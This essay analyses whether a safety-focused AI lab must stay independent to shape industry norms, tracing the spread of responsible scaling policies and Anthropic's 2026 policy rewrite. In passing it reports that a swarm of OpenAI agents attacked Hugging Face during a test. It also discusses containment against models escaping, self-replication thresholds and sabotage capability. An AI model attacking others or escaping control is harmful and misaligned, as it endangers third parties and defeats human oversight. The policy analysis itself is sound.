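# Does a safety-focused AI lab need to stay independent to influence the industry's norms?

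## The race-to-the-top argument and what independence means

Anthropic is an American AI company that makes the Claude models. Its seven founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning it trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It also warns that such models could help people build biological weapons or could escape human control. Amodei defends building them despite these risks with an argument he calls the race to the top. He claims that a developer that competes well while keeping high safety standards leads its rivals to adopt similar standards, making the industry safer than it would have been without that developer.

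The claim is about industry norms, meaning the practices that most frontier developers follow, or feel obliged to explain departing from, whether or not a law requires them. Independence is a lab's ability to set, publish and keep its safety and policy positions without another company's consent, and labs have it to varying degrees. A lab can lose its separate control altogether through absorption, when a larger company buys it or takes over its staff and technology. It can also give up some freedom by relying on larger companies for capital, computing power or customers. No company owns Anthropic, but Amazon and Google both hold large stakes in it and rent it computing power. The questions are whether a safety-focused lab changes what its rivals do, and how much that influence depends on who controls the lab.

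### Amodei's argument, step by step

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) contains the fullest version of the race-to-the-top argument, which Amodei had already been making in interviews for about two years.

In the race-to-the-top argument, a safety-focused lab has to build models that people want to buy, because it aims to show that careful development and commercial success are compatible. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes the aim as making safety something AI companies compete on.

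The lab then keeps up practices that put it at a commercial disadvantage. Amodei gave two examples in 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Anthropic paid for a mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer, for about four years before the work had any commercial value. It also held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and Amodei thinks the delay had real commercial consequences.

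In return, the lab gains customers, staff and trust. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) relays Amodei's view that safety work helps sales because businesses want models they can control and understand. He also says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for.

Rivals then copy the lab's practices. Amodei asks each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few people mention it. In a late-2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said some companies copy because they find the work inspiring, and others because they worry about looking less responsible than a competitor. Copying removes the lab's advantage, so it has to find a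 new way to stand out, and Amodei counts that as success. His example was OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how OpenAI's models should behave, which he thought had a lot in common with Anthropic's earlier method of training a model against a written list of principles.

Amodei admits that a leading lab has more power to raise other labs' standards but also speeds up the field, which he wants to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's conduct draws rivals into a faster race on capability as well as a race on safety, which is a bad trade for anyone who thinks Anthropic's own standards are too low. Amodei also concedes that a lab in second place can still raise others' standards, though less powerfully, so this influence is a weak reason for being first.

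Amodei doesn't present the race as sufficient, either. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that for some dangers it makes no difference if three out of five companies are careful and two are not, and that nobody should trust companies, including his own, to keep voluntary promises when no one is watching. The LessWrong essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* calls this the adoption problem, because pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Its example is Meta, which published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Amodei, however, had told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies all followed within a few months.

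### Three channels of influence

Amodei tends to run several kinds of influence together. They are worth separating, because they need different things from the lab.

The first way a lab can influence the industry is by example. It adopts a practice and does well, and others imitate it. To do this, the lab needs control over its own research budget and release dates, since it can't set an example by delaying a model if the decision isn't its own. It also needs a market position strong enough that rivals notice when they lose staff or contracts to it.

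Policy voice is the lab's advocacy before legislators and the public. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law based on risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators with access to the companies, and limits on the pace of development. To be heard on policy, a lab needs technical standing and the freedom to contradict the companies that fund and supply it. Anthropic contradicted them in July 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the lab declined to sign an industry letter against restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Microsoft and Nvidia backed the letter, and Google signed a few days later.

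A lab's influence through public argument also depends on whether listeners believe its motives, and this is a persistent problem for Anthropic. When Amodei argued for tighter regulation in 2025, a spokesperson for the chipmaker Nvidia told Fortune (2025) that Anthropic was lobbying for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the company asking for them, and that this was not a race to the top. The charge is easy to make and hard to refute, because a rule that makes everyone safer may also benefit a company that already complies with it.

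The third channel is the written safety policy, or safety framework, in which a developer publishes how it tests for severe risks and what safeguards it applies when a model reaches set levels of capability. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Without the lab's involvement, a rival's policy team can adapt such a policy in a few weeks, and a legislator can turn it into a bill. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei proposes a law that would require companies to disclose their safety policies, partly so that they could learn from one another and partly so that everyone could see which of them behaved better. To use this channel, a lab needs the authority to publish a policy and to keep following it even when that hurts the lab.

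If a larger company took over the lab, each of its channels of influence would probably be affected differently. The published text would survive, since rivals and governments would already have it. The lab's example would last as long as the new owner left its practices alone. Its ability to speak for itself on policy looks the most fragile, because large companies usually present a single position to governments.

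### Why some practices spread and others do not

A small invented example shows where the argument works and where it stops. The numbers are illustrative and measure nothing.

Suppose a rival adopts a practice whenever it gains more in staff, customers and reputation than it loses. Publishing a safety framework brings a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, mostly in staff time, so the rival publishes, and so does the next company. Delaying a finished model by several months brings the same gain of 3 but a loss of 10, because customers go to whoever has already released. The rival therefore releases on schedule, even if its staff admire the lab that waited.

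Competition alone is enough to spread the framework, but the delay will happen only if the payoffs change. A law with a penalty of 8 for releasing early would be enough, because waiting would then be worth 3 + 8 = 11, against a loss of 10. An agreement that every developer waits could also be enough. Most of the loss of 10 comes from customers who leave for companies that did not wait. If no company could take those customers, the loss might fall to 2, which is less than the 3 that waiting is worth.

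The same arithmetic explains why a norm can hold after its novelty has gone. Once every company has a framework, having one impresses nobody. But a company that withdrew its framework would save 1 and lose perhaps 3 in reputation, so it keeps the framework. The norm is less secure when following it later requires a larger sacrifice. Some frameworks contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Keeping that promise requires almost no sacrifice while models are far below the dangerous levels. When a model reaches them, keeping it means giving up 10, and the company has to decide again whether to do so.

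The response to Amodei's September essay fits this picture fairly well. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff), coordination among companies in democratic countries on the pace of development, and coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Altman also agreed that frontier development needed pacing, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. But neither man endorsed the full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

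Anthropic seems to make the same calculation for itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's pre-IPO prospectus on thezvi, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will accept the evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the industry does. That fits poorly with Amodei's message on the day the shares began trading, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

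### What absorption would change

Suppose one of the lab's large competitors buys it. Before the sale, the lab put pressure on every competitor by taking their recruits and customers. Afterwards, it has a direct say inside one of them. The new owner can order a delay that competition would never have produced, despite the cost of 10, if the lab's people persuade it to. A parent company with a billion users could also apply the lab's safeguards to far more products than the lab ever sold.

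An acquisition removes the lab's outside pressure on its new parent, which cannot lose an engineer or a contract to a lab it owns. Other competitors still face the combined company, but they see only the practices the parent has chosen to keep.

Amodei, who left OpenAI as its vice president of research, told the Lex Fridman Podcast that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that doing better than a company changes its behaviour more than "if they're your boss and you're arguing with them." This is the best statement of the case against absorption, though it rests on one man's experience, and he went on to found a competitor. A whole lab inside a parent company also has more leverage than one executive in a dispute with his employer, because its staff can threaten to leave together.

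### The dimensions of independence

Ownership is only one way a company can hold power over a lab. Votes and board seats determine who can dismiss the lab's leaders. Computing power matters because a lab can't stay at the frontier without chips. Sales channels matter because many business customers buy AI models through the cloud service they already use. The last dimension is freedom from government pressure, since a government can threaten a lab's contracts directly and also put pressure on its owners and suppliers.

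Four arrangements differ along these lines. In a quasi-merger, a large company hires most of a lab's staff and licenses its technology without buying the lab. In partnership dependence, a lab relies on a company that does not own it. The table gives the typical case of each arrangement, though actual contracts vary.

| Arrangement | Ownership | Votes and board seats | Computing power | Sales channels | Government pressure |
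|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | Parent holds everything | Parent decides | Parent allocates its own | Mainly the parent's products | Falls on the parent, with all its other government business at stake |
| Quasi-merger | Old company survives on paper | Formally unchanged, but the staff now answer to the large company | Large company supplies it | Mainly the large company's products | As under full ownership, for the staff who moved |
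| Partnership | Minority stake or none | Few or none for the partner | Lab rents it from the partner | Partly the partner's cloud service | Falls on the lab, and perhaps on the partner too |
| Stock-market listing | Spread among investors | Depends on the classes of shares | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls on the lab, in full view of shareholders |

Google DeepMind, inside Google, is the main example of full ownership, and Microsoft's 2024 deal with the start-up Inflection is the model for a quasi-merger. Anthropic now combines the last two rows of the table. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

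The listing changed little about voting control. The founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a sceptical column in the Los Angeles Times, points out that public shareholders have no voice in how the company is run and must take the founders' intentions on faith. That is a strength for independence as defined here, but a weakness for anyone hoping that outside owners would hold the founders to their safety promises.

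The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to purchases and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can cover the payments due within twelve months, but the rest has to come from future revenue or new capital. In the terms of the invented example, commitments like these raise the cost of delaying a model, even if no supplier asks for anything.

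Government pressure can fail, and resisting it may even help a lab commercially. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon early in 2026 over military use of its models, and Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that the company surged to the top of Apple's download charts in the days that followed. That gives some support to Amodei's idea that customers reward a stance, but a few days of consumer downloads are weak evidence about the large business contracts that bring in steady money.

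### Three hypotheses

On one view, a safety-focused lab would lose its influence on industry norms if a larger company absorbed it. Recruits can't choose the lab over a rival, and tell the rival why, unless the lab is a separate employer. A lab that needs its parent's approval for public statements will also rarely embarrass the parent. If this view is right, we would expect a lab that a large company buys to stop originating practices that others copy, or to originate only those its parent doesn't object to.

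The opposing view is that dependence has already weakened Anthropic's influence, so a purchase would remove less of it than it seems. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic is only the most striking case because it talked the most about safety. He was speaking of competition in general. If dependence on partners in particular has this effect, Anthropic should go quiet or soften its position where Amazon, Google or Microsoft has money at stake. Its refusal to sign the open-weight letter is evidence against the strong form of this claim. It is weaker evidence against a milder form, in which partners never object to a statement but their bills make every delay harder.

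A third possibility is that a lab's influence depends on its capability and market position, whoever owns it. Amodei's remark that the method works better for the leading company suggests this. If so, a lab loses influence when its models fall behind, and a well-resourced lab inside a giant company may have more influence than an independent one that cannot keep up. There is weak evidence against this from September 2026, when Altman matched Anthropic's commitment on evaluators during a quarter that thezvi describes as a rough patch in which Anthropic's models slipped relative to OpenAI's. But OpenAI had its own reason to want outside evaluators that autumn, whatever Anthropic did, because a swarm of its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July.

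### Four tests of influence

Companies that face the same risks, customers and regulators will often do similar things at about the same time, and it is easy to mistake this for one lab leading the others. Four tests help to tell the two apart: whether the lab acted first, whether rivals copied the content of what it did, whether they cited its action as a reason, and whether a common cause explains the change better. The fourth can overturn the others, because even if a lab acted first and its rivals copied its wording, they may have acted because a law was coming.

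Interpretability, the example Amodei gave in both interviews, is a fair test case. Anthropic was not quite the first to work on it. Amodei recounts in an essay that Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who did most to start the field, worked on it at Google and then at OpenAI before Anthropic existed. Anthropic concentrated the work on language models early and kept funding it. Rivals did take up the subject, and several large developers now have interpretability teams, although in the same essay Amodei was still urging Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it.

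The evidence for why rivals took up this work is mainly Amodei's own account of what happened after his recruits spoke up, and he has an obvious interest in it. thezvi adds that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may name a safety practice as the reason for joining even if it wasn't, which would mislead the company that hears it. Anthropic and its rivals may also have shared reasons to do the work. Every developer has trouble predicting what its models will do, and Amodei notes that in some fields, such as mortgage lending, the law requires companies to be able to explain their decisions, so anyone hoping to sell there has a reason to look inside the model. Anthropic very likely sped up this work, but the evidence does not show that its rivals would have neglected it otherwise.

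## How responsible scaling policies spread, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's best evidence for a race to the top is that other companies published safety policies after it did. In September 2023 it was the only company with a published policy. Two years later at least twelve companies had one, and lawmakers had begun to require them. But a small testing organisation and several governments were promoting the same idea at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the dates alone how much Anthropic's example contributed.

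### How the first policy worked

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2023) defined these as devastation, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model.

The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 is for harmless systems, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 because it could sometimes give information about biological weapons that a search engine couldn't, but too unreliably to be of practical use. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks,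 or if it shows early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic set the threshold for self-replication at a 50% success rate on a list of test tasks.

Each level has two sets of safeguards. Anthropic must have containment measures in place before it trains or stores a model, because someone could steal the model or it could escape. It must have deployment measures in place before anyone uses the model, including its own staff. At ASL-3, the containment measures must make criminals unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and ensure that even a state would face significant expense to steal them. Anthropic must not release an ASL-3 model until expert testers have tried hard to get it to help cause a catastrophe and failed.

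Under its policy's pause commitment, Anthropic has to stop training if tests during training show that a model has reached ASL-3 while the company's security is still at ASL-2. It can resume once its security catches up. If the security is ready but the protections against misuse are not, Anthropic can keep training but can't release the model. In its announcement, Anthropic also presented the commitment as an incentive, because a company that wants to build the next model has to solve the safety problem first. It already hoped for a "race to the top" if other frontier labs adopted the same standard.

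In the first version of its policy, Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to write the ASL-4 safeguards before reaching ASL-3. It also said in a footnote that it would measure a model's danger without counting the effects of other companies' language models, so it couldn't defend releasing a dangerous model on the grounds that a competitor already had.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had been developing the idea behind the scheme with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano before Anthropic adopted it. Anthropic credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the framework that "inspired our approach" and with helping to design the tests for autonomous replication.

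A week after Anthropic published its policy, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described what such policies should contain. A developer should state which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, what its current safeguards can handle, and how it will catch early warning signs. It should be prepared to pause, and it should let outsiders check that it is following the policy. METR expected more than one developer to have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. It thought voluntary commitments would not be enough, and saw them as practice for regulation.

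METR's template for these policies included an exception for situations where careful developers slow down and reckless ones don't. A developer could continue scaling if it judged the risk from other developers to be unacceptably high and had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

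### From one policy to twelve

At almost the same time, in September 2023, Britain's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the request covered, starting with "responsible capability scaling". Six companies published answers on 27 October: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023). Most of the six took much longer to adopt a framework, which is harder than answering a government's questions.

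OpenAI was the quickest, releasing its Preparedness Framework in beta in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic and a few days before the next AI summit, in Seoul.

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). They had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks.

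Most of them took nearly all of that time. METR's first comparison of the published policies, in August 2024, covered three. Meta published its framework in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic and about a week before the Paris summit. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that several more would follow within days, as companies tried to look as if they were meeting the deadline. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, and at least twelve had one by November (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).

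Amodei's claim that the other companies all followed within a few months is therefore right about OpenAI and wrong about Meta, and it overstates how quickly Google followed. During its 17-month delay, Meta kept releasing models that anyone could download, but had not published a threshold at which it would stop.

Some companies never published a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists six Seoul signatories that had not done so, including the French developer Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. Two other large Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had neither signed nor published. This is the most serious objection to relying on a race to the top. If the fear is a model that helps someone start a pandemic, the least careful capable developer matters a great deal, and competition from Anthropic seems to put the least pressure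 on companies like these.

Late starters can catch up, but not all do. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI, Zhipu (listed as Z.ai), Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba trailed well behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, partly because their frameworks were less complete or missing. By July 2026, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Meta's framework at first covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also covers loss of control over AI systems.

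### What the other companies copied

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the most useful record of what the twelve policies have in common. It counts how many of them contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies that contain it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
| Oversight of the policy (accountability) | 12 | None |
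| Plans to update the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that brings out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

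The basic structure, in which a model's capabilities determine the safeguards it needs, spread to other labs. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, which is close to Anthropic's division between deployment and containment. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". The dangers the policies cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that automate AI research.

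Promises that require little sacrifice spread furthest, as the argument in the previous section would predict. Every company says it will update its policy, which commits it to very little, while only eight name conditions for halting development. But sacrifice can't be the whole explanation, because the least common element is thorough testing, which surely requires less of it than stopping a training run. Five developers, most of them smaller, leave testing of this kind out, and some of them may lack the expertise.

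METR's count also doesn't measure how firm a promise is. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% on the commitment to halt if safeguards fall short, and eight of the twelve got 25% or less. xAI, for example, wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

The details differ enough to show that Anthropic's large rivals didn't just copy its policy. On cyberattacks, two of them went further than Anthropic, which had published its policy first. Anterola and colleagues found two cyberattack thresholds in OpenAI's framework and one in Google DeepMind's, while Anthropic wrote in the 2025 version of its policy that the right threshold was not yet clear.

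The closest matches in wording come from companies that don't compete with Anthropic at the frontier. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promises to seek outside advice on "capability and safeguards assessments", a phrase also in Anthropic's policy. Naver, a South Korean internet company, tests its models every three months or whenever their performance rises sixfold, and Anthropic's schedule also combines a time interval with a measure of growth. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, lists "autonomous replication and adaptation", METR's term from the 2023 recipe, among its dangers. METR has since drafted example frameworks, and *Published company policies* offers METR's help to labs that are considering a framework. A company could produce a respectable framework from METR's material without consulting Anthropic's.

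### How much credit Anthropic deserves

Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, but METR had the design, and Anthropic's first policy also acknowledges government proposals in Britain, the EU and the US. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer to the British government, Anthropic welcomes the government's call for such policies, agrees with it, and then writes that "this" motivated its own. That could mean Anthropic was responding to the government or merely that the two agreed. The idea was in circulation by late September 2023, when METR could already point to a speech by Donelan and a press release from a California state senator that discussed responsible scaling.

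There is little evidence that rivals gave Anthropic's policy as their reason for publishing their own. Their public explanations point to governments. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* presents the October 2023 documents as a response to Donelan's request. All twelve companies with frameworks signed the Seoul commitments, though Magic and NVIDIA signed only after the summit, and nine of the twelve published their frameworks after the summit. This isn't strong evidence against Anthropic's influence, because a company that copied a competitor out of embarrassment would be unlikely to say so. But the motive Amodei describes, fear of looking less responsible, rests on his word, as it did with interpretability.

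Two pressures that companies shared, the Paris deadline and the prospect of regulation, explain the wave of frameworks in early 2025 better than Anthropic's example does. The deadline arrived in February 2025, when nothing about Anthropic's example had changed. Companies could also see regulation coming, since the EU had passed its AI Act in 2024 and was drafting the detailed code that would go with it.

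OpenAI's framework is harder to explain that way. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, published it only three months after Anthropic's policy, with a similar structure and well before the Seoul summit set a deadline. If Anthropic's policy directly influenced anyone, it was probably OpenAI. But the British government had asked both companies the same question in September, and some of OpenAI's own staff worried about the same dangers.

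The governments' influence was partly connected to Anthropic's, though. At Seoul they asked for a specific kind of policy, with thresholds tied to safeguards, and by then Anthropic and OpenAI had shown that a company could publish such a policy and still sell its products. Stelling and colleagues observe that when one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to call it impractical. That may have helped persuade sixteen companies to sign, although nobody has shown that it did. Most likely, Anthropic made METR's design look workable, and governments then got most of the industry to adopt it. Without Anthropic, companies would probably still have adopted such frameworks, but perhaps later and in a vaguer form.

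Anthropic needed some independence to adopt its responsible scaling policy. Its board approved the policy, and changes require the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so no partner had to consent. But Google DeepMind published a framework from inside Google eight months later, so a lab with a parent company can also adopt one. The timeline doesn't show whether such a lab would have gone first.

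### From company policies to law

Legislators then made the voluntary practice a duty. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. In effect, a company must decide in advance what it would treat as more dangerous than its current model, as Anthropic had promised to do with each AI Safety Level.

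California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to address catastrophic risk. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws define such a risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. This threshold is far lower than the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's first policy.

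The laws partly address the objection about laggards, because a large developer in California can't wait 17 months to see whether its reputation suffers. The laws would also stay in force if Anthropic changed its mind or its owner changed, which supports the earlier suggestion that Anthropic's written policy is its most durable channel of influence.

The laws can't make the frameworks strict. Under SB 53, the company writes the text that the state holds it to, so a company that promises little has little to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that detailed commitments may create legal exposure, and that what counts as a violation remains unclear. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which the same researchers judged less comprehensive than its RSP. A developer can thus keep its more ambitious promises out of the document it writes for the regulator.

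### Grading the frameworks

Counting elements doesn't distinguish firm promises from vague ones. In a study at the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure the difference. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk-management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each of the twelve frameworks on every one. Zero meant that the company didn't mention the subject, and 100% meant that it dealt with it as well as anyone could. Saying that the company "may" do something scored lower than saying that it "will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

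The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks). The median company scored 18%, and Anthropic scored highest with 34%. A company that combined the best practices found across the industry would score only 54%. The table shows the results for the five companies that the researchers counted as frontier developers and for two large companies outside that group. The last column averages the three dimensions other than governance.

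| Company | Position in 2025 | Overall | Governance | Other three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier, no parent company | 34% | 49% | 29% |
| OpenAI | Frontier, no parent company | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| xAI | Frontier, no large technology parent | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier, inside Google | 20% | 12% | 23% |
| Meta | Frontier, large technology company | 21% | 15% | 23% |
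| Microsoft | Not frontier, large technology company | 18% | 25% | 16% |
| Amazon | Not frontier, large technology company | 18% | 21% | 17% |

Anthropic and OpenAI scored 49% and 35% for governance, compared with 25% and 21% for Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic and OpenAI had no parent company, but unlike Microsoft and Amazon, they were also building the most capable models in the world. A company at the frontier has more reason to appoint someone to oversee its models, and faces more questions about who that person is. The scores therefore don't establish that labs without a parent govern risk better.

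Google DeepMind and Meta complicate both explanations because they are at the frontier and part of large technology companies, yet score lower on governance than Microsoft and Amazon. Being at the frontier is therefore not enough for a good score, and neither is having no technology giant as a parent, since xAI gets only 16%. Outside the frontier group the pattern reverses, with the start-ups Magic (10%) and Cohere (7%) scoring lower than the big companies.

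OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic on the other three dimensions, so Anthropic's narrow overall lead comes entirely from governance. Google DeepMind and Meta are also ahead of Microsoft and Amazon on those three, so the frontier developers other than xAI do better in what they write about the risks themselves, regardless of who owns them.

Some of that governance lead may come from how governance is scored. Anthropic scores 75% on one criterion for having an oversight body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which a wholly owned lab would be unlikely to have. Google DeepMind loses marks for referring to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, and it may be relying on committees that Google already runs. To separate the effect of ownership from that of frontier status, one would want to compare a safety-focused lab before and after a purchase, or several such labs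 with and without parent companies. In this group, only Google DeepMind comes close to being a safety-focused lab with a parent, and one case can't show that the parent explains its score.

The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Scoring involves judgement, and a company can earn marks for having a process that works badly. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and G42 came second on governance with 38%. The main limit is that the scores cover only documents, so a careful company that publishes little would score lower than a careless one that writes well.

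### Whether companies kept their promises

xAI is the clearest case of a company that didn't. It had committed itself to sharing evaluation results, and then in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. A draft of its framework from February had contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills, and the final version, which xAI published in August, no longer contained them, as Stelling and colleagues recount. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind loosened some of its wording in 2025 as well.

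The record on older voluntary promises is uneven too. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing their model weights. That is a bad sign for the frameworks, since containing a model depends on securing its weights.

But the frameworks did change what some companies did. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger protections, including tighter security and real-time monitoring, because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. METR's approach is supposed to work this way, with a test result triggering a safeguard that burdens the company. These releases are also the best evidence that practices, not just written policies, had spread from one lab to another. None of the three had to stop training, though,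 so the releases are little evidence of whether any of them would keep a commitment to pause.

Anthropic's own record is mixed. In 2023 it promised to write the safeguards for ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. It first applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The policy then in force described some more dangerous capabilities, including help for state weapons programmes, but Stelling and colleagues found no standard in it for how Anthropic would secure or release an ASL-4 model. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so this probably didn't break the rules in force at the time. But people had reason to rely on the promise in 2023, and it was gone by 2025.

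The refusal to use rivals as an excuse also weakened. By 2025 Anthropic's policy contained a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. OpenAI had a similar provision, Google DeepMind added one that September, and Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. These similarities suggest that loopholes can become an industry norm as easily as safeguards can, though they don't prove that one company copied another. Loopholes are more dangerous when every company has them, because each company that lowers its standards gives the rest permission to do the same.

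METR had foreseen the need for an exception, but its version would have required a developer to admit to its staff and the authorities that it was no longer safe to continue. In February 2026, shortly after most of its rivals had adopted frameworks, Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitment altogether and published a long explanation.

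## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy and how rivals responded

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), began with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic now commits unconditionally only to what it expects to achieve regardless of what its rivals do, and recommends the rest to the whole industry. This is awkward for the race-to-the-top argument, because if other companies follow Anthropic when it raises its standards, they might also follow when it lowers them.

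### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) centres on a table of four dangerous capabilities. A model might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It might help expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. It might be in a position to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, or it might automate research in fields such as AI. For each capability, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

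On the threat of new, deadlier weapons, Anthropic's own commitments fall well short of what it recommends for the industry. It will apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards to a wider range of uses, and will advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that a model does not make an attack significantly more likely, even if well-resourced attackers try to misuse or steal it. That would probably require protection against theft by states, which is Security Level 4 on the scale of RAND, an American research organisation. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that this level of security is now only a recommendation. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had in place.

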